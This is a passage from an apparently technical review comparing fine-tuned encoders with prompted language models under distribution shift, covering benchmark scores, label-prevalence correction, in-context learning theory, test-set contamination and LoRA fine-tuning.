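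| Test set | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 94.8 | 96.1 / 96.2 | 96.5 / 96.5 |
| SST-2, critics' phrases | 94.4 | 87.0 / 90.5 | 91.8 / 94.4 |
| AG News, four topics | 94.6 | 87.9 / 89.7 | 91.4 / 90.6 |

Both prompted models do better than the fine-tuned models on IMDb, and Claude matches BERT on SST-2 when given examples. The fine-tuned models lead clearly on news topics and are far cheaper to run. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that labelling a million IMDb reviews costs $33 with RoBERTa and $1,175 with Claude given no examples.

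The SST-2 result may favour the fine-tuned models. The training, validation and test portions add up to 67,349 examples, the size of SST-2's original training set. That set includes many phrases cut from the same sentences, so a random split would put phrases from the same sentence in both the training and the test data.

Valdes Gonzalez did not test the fine-tuned models on another source, but the 2020 film-review results allow a rough comparison. RoBERTa scored 92.8% on IMDb after training on SST-2, and 91.0% on SST-2 after training on IMDb. Prompted without examples, Claude scored 96.5% on IMDb and 91.8% on SST-2, and GPT-4o scored 96.1% and 87.0%. Claude therefore beat the RoBERTa trained on the other source by about 4 points on IMDb and 1 on SST-2, while GPT-4o did better than RoBERTa on IMDb but worse on SST-2. The two studies used different SST-2 test examples, so small differences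 mean little.

A prompted model's performance depends heavily on its size. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of classification without task-specific training, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters averaged an F1 of 0.28 and one with a billion averaged 0.36. The best instruction-following language model tested, Mistral-Nemo, has 12 billion parameters and reached 0.67. An 8-billion-parameter reranker, a model trained to score how well two texts match, scored about 5 points higher than Mistral-Nemo.

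*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) estimates how many labelled examples fine-tuning needs to beat prompting. It compares DeBERTa-v3-large, a fine-tuned encoder, with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options supplied by the user. DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and with 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, a set of requests with 64 intents. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

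Most of the difference between hate speech and HWU64 comes from the number of categories. Hate speech has three, so both budgets amount to roughly 35 to 80 examples per category. On each request, however, the models chose among 3 to 22 options. These always included the correct one, and on the intent sets they came from the same group of related intents. The label counts might differ for a real system that has to choose among all 150 intents.

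Both studies tested the fine-tuned models on text from the same source as their training data. Neither covers inference or paraphrase, so they do not show whether newer prompted models keep the lead that the OpenAI models had on BOSS's shifted inference sets.

### What counts as shifted text for a prompted model

A zero-shot model has no training examples for the task, so SQuAD is no more in-distribution for it than Reddit is. Its scores on the two may differ because one is harder. Claude's 5-point gap between IMDb and SST-2, for example, is not a drop in the sense used for RoBERTa.

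One alternative is to measure how far a text is from what the model saw in pretraining. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, did this with Wikipedia's revision histories. They took passages from six question-answering datasets and found later versions, edited by Wikipedia's users, that still contained the answers. They measured how similar each edited passage was to the closest paragraph from the same article in the model's training data. They tested eight models, without giving them examples, that had between 1 and 13 billion parameters and whose developers had published the training data.

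Accuracy generally fell as passages became less similar to the training text. A straight line fitted to each model's results had an average slope of about 66, so accuracy fell by about 6.6 points for every 0.1 drop in similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The slopes had a standard deviation of 42. The slope was 24 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, and 84 on a later version of SQuAD. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Human accuracy did not fall consistently with similarity, so the edited passages were probably not much harder to understand.

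The most extreme result was on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because Wu and colleagues removed every question that the model could answer without the passage. The remaining questions are ones it gets wrong without the passage, so it would score close to zero if it ignored the passage. The least similar group may also have been very small, since 12.5% is exactly one in eight.

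Prompted models therefore seem to have a kind of home source, although it is much larger than a fine-tuned model's. The models tested are small by current standards, and the test can't be repeated on models whose training data is secret.

A prompted model can also make implicit assumptions about how common each label is. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank that sends customer messages to different departments. One message in ten is normally a complaint, but after an outage four in ten are. A classifier that was trained on the old mix can adjust for this. If the content of complaints and other messages stays the same, the odds that a message is a complaint should rise by a factor of

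$$\frac{0.4/0.6}{0.1/0.9} = 6$$

A message that previously had a 50% chance of being a complaint now has an 86% chance. The adjustment needs the old frequency, which a zero-shot model does not have. Iqbal and colleagues replaced it with the model's average prediction over *n* unlabelled texts:

$$\hat{\pi}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x_i)$$

On CLINC150, the implicit prior of every zero-shot system was close to the true mix of labels, differing by at most 3 percentage points in total. On financial sentiment, between 17 and 38 percentage points of probability would have to move between labels to match the true mix. Some prompted models therefore lean towards particular labels before seeing any text.

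When the researchers changed the mix of labels in the test data, prompting had no clear advantage. In the main test, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's on one of five datasets, financial sentiment, where the difference was 1.7 points. Across 2,000 simulated changes covering a wider range, the average difference was at most one point on any dataset. Correcting with the implicit prior lowered Jev's error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, and recalibrating with labelled examples lowered it much further. These tests only resampled existing texts, so they don't measure what happens when the wording changes too.

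Theoretical work also gives reason to doubt that in-context learning is robust by nature. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed a one-layer transformer that predicts a number for a new input from solved examples in the prompt. After training, the model finds the examples whose input matches the new one and copies their answer. Suppose that there are *K* possible inputs and *u* is the new one. The share of attention that goes to the matching examples is

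$$\frac{e^{\alpha_u}}{e^{\alpha_u} + \sum_{u' \neq u} e^{\beta_{u',u}}}$$

where α measures how strongly the model links an input to itself and β how strongly it links it to a different input. If the test inputs point in directions at right angles to all the training inputs, α and β are both zero. With ten possible inputs, the model then gives the matching examples only 10% of its attention, and its prediction is no better than a guess. Real models have seen far more varied text, so complete failure of this kind is unlikely, but the toy model shows that in-context learning also relies on representations learned in training.

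What users ask can also shift. Seegmiller and Preum found that models fine-tuned on mismatched prompts lost 73% of comparisons on average, but the rate varied widely with the kind of shift. For prompts from a later period, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, with the rest mostly ties. When the user group or location changed, it lost about 88% and won no more than 2%.

The measured difference between the prompts doesn't explain this gap. Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE, which measures how much two collections of text overlap. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96, prompts from different periods 0.54, and prompts from different user groups 0.61. Prompts from different user groups were thus slightly more alike than those from different periods, yet their loss rate was twice as high.

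The way the researchers built the comparisons may be part of the reason. In the time test, the better-matched model trained on all prompts up to the test period. The mismatched model could have had access to most of the same prompts. The training sets for different user groups did not overlap in this way. Frequent users often reused a template with small changes. A model trained on that group could learn to answer the template itself, which would give it a large advantage on similar test prompts.

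In these results, a model fine-tuned on one group's prompts does badly on a second group's test compared with a model fine-tuned on the second group's prompts. The study did not include the same models without fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning destroyed some broader ability.

### Test sets in the pretraining data

IMDb and SST-2 have been public for over a decade, so a language model may have seen the test reviews together with their labels. Yuan and colleagues warned that such contamination could have inflated the language models' results on BOSS, and that they could be sure only of a shift in time. They called for test data released after a model's pretraining data ends.

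A simple calculation shows where contamination would matter most. If a model would get a share *a* of the answers right without help, and has memorised the answers to a random share *m* of the test set, its score is

$$a + m(1 - a)$$

Memorising 20% of the answers would raise a model's accuracy from 95% to 96% on an easy test set, but from 50% to 60% on a hard one. Memorisation therefore raises scores more on hard sets, where prompted models also seemed to have the largest advantage.

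text-davinci-003 scored 68.9% on BOSS's tweets, against 49.9% for the fine-tuned model. For contamination to explain the whole lead, text-davinci-003 would have had to memorise about 38% of the test labels. That is a lot for a collection of over 20,000 tweets, so contamination probably doesn't explain all of the lead, though memorising a smaller share could explain some of it.

Researchers can check for contamination directly only if they can search the training data. Wu and colleagues used the search engine infini-gram to look for exact copies of their edited passages in training data. They found copies of between 0.18% and 8.69% of the passages, depending on the model and dataset, and considered this too little to affect their findings much. For some models they could search only the pretraining text, not the later training data. An exact search also misses lightly altered copies.

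Their other safeguard was to ask each question without its passage and discard those the model answered correctly. This works for reading comprehension, where a model shouldn't be able to answer without the passage, but not for sentiment, where removing the review leaves nothing to classify. Outside researchers can't search the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude either, so the most reliable option for these models is to use newly written and labelled text.

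### Fine-tuning that preserves more

If fine-tuning damages useful representations, a gentler method might keep them. One proposal is to train the new output layer first, with the encoder frozen, and only then to fine-tune the whole model. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model that turns an input *x* into features *Bx* and predicts *v* · *Bx*, where *B* is the pretrained encoder and *v* the new output layer. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for the encoder is

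$$\nabla_B L = (v \cdot Bx - y)\, v x^{\top}$$

A new output layer starts with random weights, so the error in brackets is large and the encoder changes a lot in its first steps. These changes affect only the directions spanned by the training inputs. For an unfamiliar input *x′* at right angles to every training input *x*, *x*ᵀ*x′* is zero and the features *Bx′* stay the same. But the output layer has adapted to the altered features of the training inputs, so it may predict poorly from the unaltered ones. If the output layer fits well before the encoder starts to change, the error is small and the encoder changes less.

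Awadalla and colleagues did not test this method, but they made a relevant comparison. They fine-tuned models on a few examples, giving some a new layer that marks the answer and training others to write the answer, which needs no new layer. The models with the new layer were close to the trend line for full fine-tuning, while those without it were more robust. We would expect this if a random new layer does damage. But the new layer may not explain the difference, since the two methods also differ in what the model has to produce, and the two most robust models were larger than the others.

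Training only the output layer is not a good alternative, because RoBERTa lost much of its accuracy on 20 Newsgroups that way. Methods such as LoRA, which change only a small number of weights, do not reliably preserve the pretrained behaviour either. LoRA did not improve robustness in the question-answering tests, and Seegmiller and Preum's mismatched models lost despite using it.

Iqbal and colleagues provide a more direct example with Nimble-9B, which is the language model Qwen3.5-9B with a LoRA adapter trained on the general task of choosing among options. The adapter improved calibration on both intent datasets but lowered F1 on financial sentiment by 12 points, and the loss remained when they changed the prompt format. Because the two models differ only in the adapter, this is good evidence that light fine-tuning can reduce a competence the pretrained model already had.

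By contrast, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, did better on all five datasets after LoRA fine-tuning on 500 labelled examples of the task itself, but only on text from the same source as those examples.
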